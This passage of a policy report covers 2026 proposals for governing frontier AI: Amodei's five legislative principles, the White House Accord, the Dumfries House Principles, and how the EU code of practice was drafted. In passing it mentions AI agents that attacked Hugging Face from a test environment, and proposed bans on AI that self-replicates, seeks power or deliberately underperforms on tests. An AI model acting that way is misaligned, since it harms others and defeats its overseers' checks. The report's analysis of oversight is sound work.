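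He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for resident supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally.

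The second step is legally risky, because competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. By November lawyers were advising laboratories on the antitrust risk, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about deception or loss of control. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger. The argument is persuasive only if companies spend the time on safety. A developer that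 delayed training its next model but used the delay to find better training methods might catch up within weeks.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing about them. The table also draws on Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

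| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally and release it; they disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed outsiders test models; regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use | Tests its models before release |
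| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait | Is trying out a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency can block training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

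The largest change since June is that regulators could intervene inside the company. A power to stop releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began in a test environment. It also would not apply to a company that did not release its best model but used it to build a better one. The second, fourth and fifth principles cover such a company.

The waiting period, the most original of the five ideas, would still let a company use the new model for safety and security work while its researchers studied how the model behaves. Mynavi News reports that Amodei sees Anthropic's trial as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. He wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is testing. The exception for safety work could be hard to police, because a model that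 helps to write better monitoring software may also be improving tools that speed up the next training run.

The fifth principle is still mostly unspecified. Diario TI notes that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power but proposes no values for them. That leaves the hardest question, where to set the thresholds, to an agency. An agency is probably the right body to decide, although much of the proposal's strictness depends on the values it chooses.

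He added that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness even if it has followed the rules. A federal law that overrode state laws and shielded compliant companies from lawsuits could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

Anthropic has taken temporary measures of its own. It moved the start of its next large training run from November to January and may postpone it again if its safety and security work falls short. Dozens of technical staff have moved to that work, and the company is transferring more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei says the delay is not a response to any incident. He describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise, although he hopes to formalise them over time.

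Safety-minded critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. The blogger Thezvi agrees with most of it but doubts that the tests would have "teeth", since the main laboratories already test their models and a reluctant company could game a required risk report. Thezvi is also dissatisfied that Amodei, who believes AI can be built safely and promises to stop if he ever concludes otherwise, doesn't explain how he would find out. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that slowing down is not enough and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The same article concedes that Amodei's proposal has more detail and clearer limits than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

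Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he does not want to lose the medical and scientific benefits. The first objection applies only to a halt that China did not join. He has not made clear whether he would support a halt that included everybody.

### Where the other leaders stand

Altman's position is fairly close to Amodei's. In late July he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. In November OpenAI took the first of Amodei's three steps by letting in outside assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure room on site, discussions with employees, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. Thezvi calls the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic an excellent commitment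 that has not been fully kept in practice. The evaluators have less access than employees, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Altman also worries about concentrated power, a concern that is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. He compares AGI to the "ring of power" in Tolkien's novels, which drives people to do crazy things, and proposes sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. A slowdown managed by a few companies and governments would give them more control over who gets the technology, at least for a while.

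At Buckingham Palace, Hassabis asked for more time and far more safety research, which is more consistent with slowing AI development than with racing. But because he no longer runs Google's AI work, his support commits Google to very little.

Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for at least six months, but launched xAI a few months later. In September 2026, he signed a text at the White House that includes no call for anyone to slow down.

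Huang's rule is that each company should hold back an unsafe product and keep engineering. This has practical advantages over Amodei's plan. It needs no treaty and no agreement between competitors that a court might call a cartel, and a company cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an industry standard. It also matches how engineers normally work, since they don't stop designing all bridges when one cracks.

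His rule is much less convincing before there is a product to release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale, so "hold back the product" would not have helped OpenAI deal with them. It is also unclear whether a company can judge its own safety when, as Pachocki thinks, nobody has solved the underlying problem.

Huang's view nevertheless became the basis of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Amodei, Musk and Huang. They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

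Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the Accord's four layers of checks. A company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the monitoring again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that problems get fixed.

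Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

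That is a little harsh, because the outside auditor is a real addition for a company that had none. But the auditor reports to the board and doesn't have to tell the public, and no finding would require a company to withhold a model or stop training it. On that point the Accord is weaker than the Seoul Commitments, which at least five of the six companies had already accepted.

Zuckerberg called the Accord a "significant positive step" that should make people more confident that each laboratory's technology "will work as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He also called it a starting point for standards across the industry. On this view, good controls and repeated audits inside each company make AI safe, and the speed of progress is a separate matter. Zuckerberg has another reason to distrust central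 control. In a July 2025 letter, he argued for "personal superintelligence" that individuals direct towards their own goals, in contrast to companies that would direct it centrally towards automating work. He conceded in the letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

Amodei signed the Accord too, and in November he cited it as support for embedded evaluators. This is a generous reading, because an auditor who checks whether a company's controls operate "as intended" doesn't question what they are intended to do, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access might find that the company had been worrying about the wrong things. The signers did agree that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law "over time". Two months later, Amodei asked Congress to legislate.

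## What do the texts have in common, and what do they leave out?

By 2019, governments, companies and charities had published so many lists of AI principles that researchers began to compare them. The lists mostly named the same values, and few included any means of enforcement.

### Counting the older lists

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) covers 84 documents found through a systematic search, most of them from after 2016. Jobin and her colleagues coded each text by hand and sorted the results into eleven broad principles. None appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) groups 47 principles from a selection of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) identifies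 17 principles in 200 documents from 37 countries.

The researchers drew their categories slightly differently, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Share of documents that mention | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | Corrêa and colleagues, 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 83% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 76% |
| Safety, or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% | 78% |
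| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% | 67% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 69% |

Fjeld and colleagues got the highest figures, probably because they chose prominent documents, which are likely to cover more subjects than the average company's ethics page. The three counts are otherwise similar.

The documents are not independent of each other, so their similarity is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it seems. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* reproduces several national lists, and the one in Brazil's AI strategy repeats the OECD's five principles almost word for word, so anyone counting documents will count those principles twice. In addition, about two thirds of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected came from North America and western Europe.

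Jobin and colleagues thought the agreement was fairly thin, because the guidelines differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Transparency, for instance, could mean explaining a decision to the person it affected or telling an auditor which data had gone into the system, and a company can do either without the other.

In *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant (2021) examined 634 soft-law programmes from before 2020 and found that only about 31% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. This figure probably overstates how many were enforced in practice, because an organisation's own ethics committee could count as a mechanism, and a mechanism that exists on paper may never have constrained anyone.

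Researchers have since started to count requirements, which give developers a better idea of what to do than values do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* is one such count.

### Six texts side by side

The next table compares the OECD's principles, as amended in 2024, with five texts on frontier AI. "Yes" means the text has a provision on the subject. "Partly" means the text covers only some of the subject or mentions it in passing.

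| | OECD principles | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Commitments | Paris Call | Burnham's guardrails | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red lines | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
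| Shared benefits | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Work | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Environment | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on pace | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Deadlines for developers | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sanctions | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Transparency is the only subject with a provision in all six texts, and sanctions are the only one missing from all six. This makes sense because a company can usually decide for itself how much to disclose, so it gives up little by promising transparency, whereas somebody else would have to impose a sanction.

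The Seoul Commitments contain the only deadline, and it applied to publishing safety frameworks, not to making any model safer. The companies at Seoul also came closest to limiting the pace of development when they promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not reduce. But that promise applies to each model separately, so a company whose safeguards kept up could develop models as fast as it liked.

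The Dumfries House Principles cover the most subjects but contain no commitment from any company. The two are probably connected, since it is easier to add a subject to a list when nobody has to act on it. The ten headings in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026) range from progress and prudence to education for disadvantaged young people. One extends the principles to the physical world, which Faisal explains as robots and self-driving cars. Faisal also reports that the drafters want to protect entry-level jobs for young people. Texts on frontier AI rarely cover either subject.

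The five-page full text also clarifies one of the vaguer principles. According to Faisal, the "burdens" that people should share fairly include AI's use of energy, water and land. That makes the environmental part more specific than the heading suggests, though a company can share a burden fairly without reducing it. The red lines on biological weapons, self-replication and attacks on critical systems appear in the explanatory text but not in the ten headings, so someone who reads only the short list would miss them.

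The biggest gap in the Dumfries House Principles is incident reporting. OpenAI had disclosed six incidents the day before the group first met, so the participants can hardly have overlooked the subject. They could have promised to tell each other about such incidents without a regulator or a treaty, and the Paris Call already contained such a promise.

### What the frontier texts added

The older lists were mostly written for systems that make decisions about a person, such as refusing a loan. That person would want to know the reason, be sure that the system had not discriminated, and have some control over the data it used. Transparency, fairness and privacy suit this case well.

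Principles such as explainability and a right of appeal are much less useful against a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. The victims may never have used the model, it made no decision about them that they could appeal against, and an explanation of how it works would not protect them. The governments at Bletchley therefore concentrated on what a model can do. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), they were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and about unintended harm as well as deliberate misuse.

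The meaning of "human control" has changed. Fjeld and colleagues found it in 69% of the documents they studied, where it included the right to have a person review an automated decision or to opt out of automated decisions. Burnham's first guardrail concerns whether people can step in when AI goes wrong. A bank could offer every customer a human review and still depend on a model that its developer could not stop.

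The frontier texts also added tests for dangerous capabilities, outside evaluators, incident reporting and ways to interrupt a model. Most of these additions build on each other. For example, the signers of the Paris Call plan to base their common evaluation framework on the work of an international network of government testing bodies, ABC Color reports. An older list of principles did not need such a network because an organisation can check its own lending data for bias.

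The newest idea is that a developer might decide not to build a system. The older lists cover how to build and use AI well, and almost all assume that somebody will build it. In Seoul, companies agreed in writing that there could be a model they should not develop.

But the narrower frontier texts also lost some subjects. The Seoul Commitments, the Paris Call and Burnham's guardrails have no provision on work or on AI's own use of energy and water, and privacy is neither one of the guardrails nor one of the ten Dumfries House headings. Keeping a text on catastrophic risk short makes sense, since negotiators who add jobs and electricity may lose signatories. But it is worse for the people affected, because the Paris Call, for example, contains nothing useful to someone who loses a job to a frontier model that has passed every safety test.

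Some campaigners have asked for the deadlines and enforcement that the texts lack. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI and put them into operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not.

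The campaigners did not specify any red lines in that statement. The Dumfries House text has three red lines but no date. When it was published, the campaigners' deadline was less than four weeks away and there was no sign of such an agreement. The content of the red lines may be the easier part to negotiate. In 2024, according to Transformer, a group that included senior Chinese scientists had already called for a ban on AI that replicates or carries out cyberattacks by itself, seeks power, or deliberately does badly on tests. The bans on self-replication and cyberattacks are close to what the Dumfries House drafters proposed two years later.

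### Three clauses on the same problem

Rating a few clauses on obligation, precision and delegation helps show how much a text demands, which a table of subjects cannot do. Suppose a company is halfway through training a model. Its tests suggest that the model could help an expert design a new pathogen, and no safeguard yet reliably prevents this. Three texts each have a clause that applies to this situation.

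| Clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House, on prudence | None: prudence "is common sense" | Very low: "prudence" | None: "common sense" |
| Seoul, on intolerable risks | Low: companies "commit" | Medium: not "at all", but with their own "thresholds" | Very low: outsiders help "as appropriate" |
| Paris Call, on safety standards | Low: "strict compliance", but in a declaration | Low for now: "rigorous" | Medium: "competent national authorities" |

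The Dumfries House clause uses the verb "is", so it describes prudence without telling anyone to practise it. A company could stop training, train more slowly, or continue while its staff work on better safeguards, and defend any of these choices as prudent. The phrase "common sense" also lets everyone decide for themselves what counts as prudent.

In Seoul, companies used the word "commit", which makes their statement a promise rather than an opinion. The promise has no legal force, but a journalist can ask a particular company whether it kept its word. It clearly requires a company not to develop a model if it cannot bring the risk below its threshold. The promise is only moderately precise, however, because each company writes its own threshold, with outside help only "as appropriate". If a threshold covers help for novices but not for experts, the promise does not apply to a model that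 helps only experts.

The Paris Call has the sternest language but may require the least in this case. "Strict compliance" sounds like law, but the declaration has no penalties. "Rigorous" has no definite meaning until an authority writes a standard, so a company in a country without such a standard could finish the model and still comply. But the clause gives the decision to someone other than the developer, which neither of the others does.

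The ratings could change quickly even if the wording stayed the same. If a national authority adopted a precise standard on biological risk next month, the Paris Call clause would become the most demanding of the three. The Dumfries House clause isn't tied to outside rules, so its rating wouldn't change. A text that combined Seoul's promise not to develop the model with a threshold set by an outside authority would be much stronger than either.

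### How agreement on words can hide disagreement

Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that such lists can conceal political and moral disagreements. People can all endorse "fairness" because each interprets it in their own way, but the dispute returns when someone has to apply the word.

People who disagree about what is fair can all sincerely support the Dumfries House principle of sharing benefits and burdens "fairly". Suppose that a data centre earns its owner $100 million a year. The town next to it collects $5 million in tax, but its residents pay $4 million more for electricity. One reader might call this fair because the town is $1 million better off and its council agreed to the project, while another might call it unfair because the owner gets about 99% of the gain. More information would not settle their disagreement, since they already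 agree on every number.

Prudence has the same problem. According to Freedom Bunker, Huang opposed a coordinated pause at Dumfries House, then days later told the journalist Ezra Klein that if the laboratories cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Taken literally, this is more drastic than anything in Amodei's five principles. The word "prudence" does not specify who decides that a model cannot be made safe, or on what evidence.

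Even the first supporters of the Dumfries House Principles seem to have wanted different things from them. Hassabis valued the initiative for looking "beyond regulation". Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles, but Infobae reports that he told the BBC companies cannot keep deciding by themselves what happens. He thinks governments should now listen to the developers' own warnings. The two positions are compatible, but the men's shared support gives a minister little guidance on how to act on the principles.

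Vague principles can work in some professions. Doctors have long relied on general ones, such as avoiding harm and treating people justly. Mittelstadt gives four reasons why AI developers are in a worse position:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, while a developer also has to serve customers and investors whose interests may conflict with the public's.
- Medicine has a long history of professional norms about what a good doctor does.
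- Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees.
- A doctor who ignores the principles can lose a licence or face a lawsuit.

The third of his differences is smaller now than in 2019, because frontier developers have methods that hardly existed then, including capability tests and safety frameworks. The fourth is still large. An engineer who ignores a safety framework may lose a job, but has no licence to lose and may be hired by another laboratory. The first has probably grown, because companies have since taken in enormous investments on which they are expected to earn a return.

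### The case for vague terms

Defenders of vague principles reply that people who disagree have to start somewhere. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement that leaves such disagreements unsettled an "incompletely theorized agreement". People writing a constitution can agree to protect free speech while disagreeing about which speech to protect, and leave the hard cases to later judges. If they insisted on settling every case first, they might end up with no constitution. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could support some of the same policies without first agreeing which concern matters more.

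The history of the summits gives this reply some support. The Bletchley Declaration required almost nothing of developers, but the governments at Bletchley also agreed that South Korea would co-host another summit within about six months, and that summit produced the much more precise Seoul Commitments. The declaration does not fully explain those commitments, because several of the same companies had already made promises to the White House before Bletchley. Still, the sequence shows that a vague agreement need not prevent a better one soon afterwards.

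The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, instead turned to broad aims that required less of frontier developers. Vague terms seem to help most when the parties have already scheduled another meeting and know what they must settle there. Burnham's guardrails have this advantage because technical standards are due before a G20 meeting in Miami.

Elizabeth Seger, in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), was more sceptical about principles as a starting point than their defenders usually are. Seger accepted that general principles are hard to turn into rules for engineers, and thought the main value of principles was their influence on the culture of AI development. On this view, developers who hear principles often enough come to treat certain questions as a normal part of their work, and might, for example, ask whether a model should exist before asking how to release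 it.

This is plausible, and it explains how a principle could be useful without being precise, but it is very hard to test. The employees who petitioned for a slower pace in July 2026 may have been influenced by years of talk about responsibility, or they may just have been frightened by what they saw at work. Cultural influence is also slow, which is a disadvantage because models may improve faster than people's ability to oversee them, as AISI warned in November.

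Rivals can also agree on precise terms. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons without needing a shared view of fairness, human dignity or democracy, because each had his own reasons to want it. Rivals might similarly each have reasons to want a ban on AI that helps make biological weapons. Negotiators may therefore find it easier to agree on some precise red lines than on a broad principle such as fairness, provided each side can check that the other is complying.

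## How are such texts drafted, and who decides the wording?

A text's precision depends partly on who had to accept its wording. Conference participants voted on the Asilomar AI Principles, an expert group outlined the OECD's principles before governments adopted them, and diplomats negotiated the Bletchley Declaration. In the EU, thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a simple way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

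| | Asilomar, 2017 | OECD, 2019 | Bletchley, 2023 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the pen | The Future of Life Institute | An expert group, then a committee of governments | British officials | Thirteen independent experts |
| Who could block | Just over 10% of the attendees | Any member state | No single government, though each could refuse to sign | The European Commission and member states; companies could refuse to sign |
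| What was public | The final text | The final text and, later, the experts' work | The final text | Three drafts and the final text |
| How long it took | Two and a half days, after earlier surveys | One year | Under five months | Just over nine months |

### Asilomar, the OECD and Bletchley

The Future of Life Institute collected published views on how to manage AI and condensed them into a list of principles. Before the conference at Asilomar, California, it surveyed the invited attendees and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added several new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The institute then surveyed all attendees about every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported, according to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). That account does not give the number of candidates,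 so outsiders can't tell how many ideas failed or how narrowly.

With 100 voters, 11 could block a principle. Such a high threshold favours wording that people can accept for opposite reasons. The "capability caution" principle, for example, advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took it as a reason to prepare for AI that is as capable as possible. Dan Weld, another computer scientist, also agreed with it but disliked its hint that superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from job losses. Nearly 2,300 people soon endorsed the principles, Gizmodo reported, but they could not change the wording, which was already final.

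At the OECD, experts made proposals and governments decided. A committee of member governments agreed in May 2018 to set up an expert group, which had more than 50 members. OECD publicity material lists representatives of 20 governments among them, along with people from business, trade unions, civil society and universities. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's work into a draft and approved it in March, and ministers adopted it in May, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Because the OECD makes recommendations by mutual agreement, any of its 36 member governments could have blocked the text, while experts from outside government, such as trade unionists, could only try to persuade them.

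The Bletchley Declaration went through no public drafts. Britain announced the summit in June 2023, and its officials agreed the wording with other governments before the delegates met. Outsiders, including Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, were already commenting on the finished declaration on the first of the summit's two days, so the ministers and executives who attended can have had little influence on it once they arrived. A government that disliked the text could stay away without stopping the others, but Britain badly wanted both the United States and China to sign, which probably gave those two more say than most. The wording had to suit governments that planned to regulate AI and those that did not. Pinsent Masons quotes a passage in which the signatories agree to consider a "pro-innovation" and proportionate approach, which both kinds of government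 could claim to have.

### One clause in the EU code

The EU's procedure was the most open of the four and the most bitterly disputed, probably in part because people could see what was changing. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, chose the thirteen experts for their knowledge and their lack of financial interests in the industry. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After each draft, participants could send written comments and attend working groups before the experts revised the text. The first draft drew 354 submissions.

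One of the main disputes was about discrimination. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as those to public safety or fundamental rights. The code had to specify which dangers counted. If thousands of employers used the same model to rank job applicants and it scored women unfairly low, for instance, the harm could be much larger than one biased manager could cause.

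The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, asked the drafters to remove the words "large-scale" and "illegal", so that developers would also have to look for smaller or lawful forms of unfair treatment.

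The drafters kept both words. In the second draft, published on 19 December, they also created a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration", which developers could choose to ignore. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to be moved to that list, according to confidential papers described in *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made the change. A developer would have to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it met those conditions.

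The order of events makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that the companies influenced the drafters. There was also a legal argument for the change. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the strongest models, whereas even quite simple software can discriminate against job applicants. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow, because the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. The narrow reading suited Google, but the drafters could have reached it without Google's help.

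Civil society groups objected to the change in a joint letter published by CDT (2025), pointing out that outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had selected. Members of the European Parliament called the narrowing of the Act a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

The final code of 10 July 2025 dropped the optional list and included fundamental rights among the types of risk that developers should consider. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, welcome this as the end of the hierarchy. That slightly overstates the change, because the code still specifies four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and discrimination is not one of them. Torchio and Goodger want a future revision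 to add it by name. The final clause is stronger than the one in the third draft but weaker than the one in the first, and it does not adopt CDT's broader version.

The second draft included a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers, but the final text did not. The drafters kept outside evaluation, and evaluators are to get free access to the most capable versions of new models, although a developer can avoid this if a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. On copyright, the drafters replaced a duty to check other people's datasets with one to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

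### Who had the drafters' attention

Other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, as Google complained to the Commission in January 2025, but developers had more access to the experts writing the code. They had their own workshops with these experts, which about 350 other organisations could not attend. At ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves, so they showed agreement with emojis. According to one participant who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible.

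It is reasonable to give developers extra time, since they have to follow the code. But the process favoured organisations with large staffs. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). A company can assign a team of lawyers to this, whereas many charities had one or two people following the whole process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even people who praised the process as inclusive found its speed and technical difficulty an obstacle.

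Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process, some of whom reviewed or summarised the written comments. The lead firm, Wavestone, won a partner award from Microsoft while doing this work. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that two campaign groups were taking the matter to the EU's ombudsman. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted thought such ties were legal and not automatically a conflict of interest. The ties are still awkward, because a busy drafter may read only the summary of a comment.

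The threat not to sign gave companies leverage, most of all at the end of the drafting, because a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that a few American companies got exclusive access to the latest version of the text while the other participants waited. They argued that the Commission had more bargaining power than it was using, because it could adopt the code without the companies' signatures. Meta announced in February, five months before the text was final, that it would not sign, which suggests that better wording might not have changed its mind.

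### How consensus produces "where appropriate"

Suppose ten governments are discussing the sentence "Developers must let outside experts test their models before release". Nine accept it. The tenth has a developer that works for its army and does not want foreigners near the model. The nine can drop the sentence, go ahead without the tenth, or add "where appropriate". Adding the words is easiest, because the sentence stays in the text and everyone can sign. But the exception then applies to all ten governments, including those that never needed it, and nobody has to explain what makes a test inappropriate.

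Most of these texts contain qualifying phrases. One Asilomar principle is that AI systems should be safe, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Under the OECD's current text, developers should explain the data and logic behind a decision "where feasible and useful".

Some qualifiers reflect real constraints. Nobody in 2017 knew how to verify that a complex AI system was safe, so an unqualified requirement to do so would have been impossible to meet. In the EU code's second draft, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) used "where appropriate" to allow small companies simpler ways of complying, and gave limited money as the reason. It also matters who decides what is appropriate. Under the EU code, a regulator can review a company's decision, but under the OECD principles the developer mostly decides for itself, unless its government has passed a law on the subject.

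Drafters can be much blunter when they need nobody else's agreement. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles that the conference's organisers then adopted themselves, on the basis of the discussions. All seven headings contain "must", and the second principle forbids AI systems to initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons. No government had to sign the text, so it shows what the organisers think but gives little indication of what any nuclear power would accept.

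Consensus also makes lists longer. Writing in The Conversation, the philosopher John Tasioulas, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt noticed this in the Bletchley declaration. It lists privacy as well as human rights, and "ethics" as well as fairness, though the terms in each pair overlap. This is probably because adding a word pleases the delegation that asked for it and hardly bothers the others, whereas deleting one offends somebody.

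### What private talks hide

Confidential talks, such as those on the Dumfries House Principles, make it easier for rival executives to be candid and for politicians to compromise. A minister who has publicly demanded a ban will look weak if she settles for a reporting duty, so she may refuse a compromise she would have accepted in private.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can see what the parties agreed but not what they gave up. Anyone can trace how the EU code's treatment of discrimination changed because the drafts were public. If the Commission had published only the final version, readers would have seen a mention of fundamental rights and might have thought it a small victory. Somebody at Bletchley may have proposed mandatory testing and withdrawn it to keep another government's support, but there are no drafts to check.

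The EU process was not fully open either. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops, and experts involved told Torchio and Goodger that openness declined from around the third draft. The whistleblower protections disappeared during those months. Drafters could keep the advantages of private talks and still publish each draft with a short explanation of the main changes. Readers could then see what the parties had traded without learning who said what.

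### Should developers help write the rules?

Tasioulas, Landemore and Shadbolt objected to Bletchley's untidy list, but they were more concerned that presenting AI as a "safety" problem would make it look like a technical matter for experts in companies and government. The declaration turned out broader than they expected, and they credited the summit with bringing in China. But somebody still has to interpret values such as fairness and decide which come first when they conflict. The three writers think this requires wide democratic participation, because the people affected by AI have as much right to a view as the people who build it.

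The public took little part before the summit. The minister for AI pointed to earlier consultations on national policy, each with about 400 responses. For the summit itself, the public could take part only in question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn, according to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan*. Trade unions and campaign groups called the event "dominated by Big Tech" in an open letter, which Marcus says in *The UK AI Summit* that he signed.

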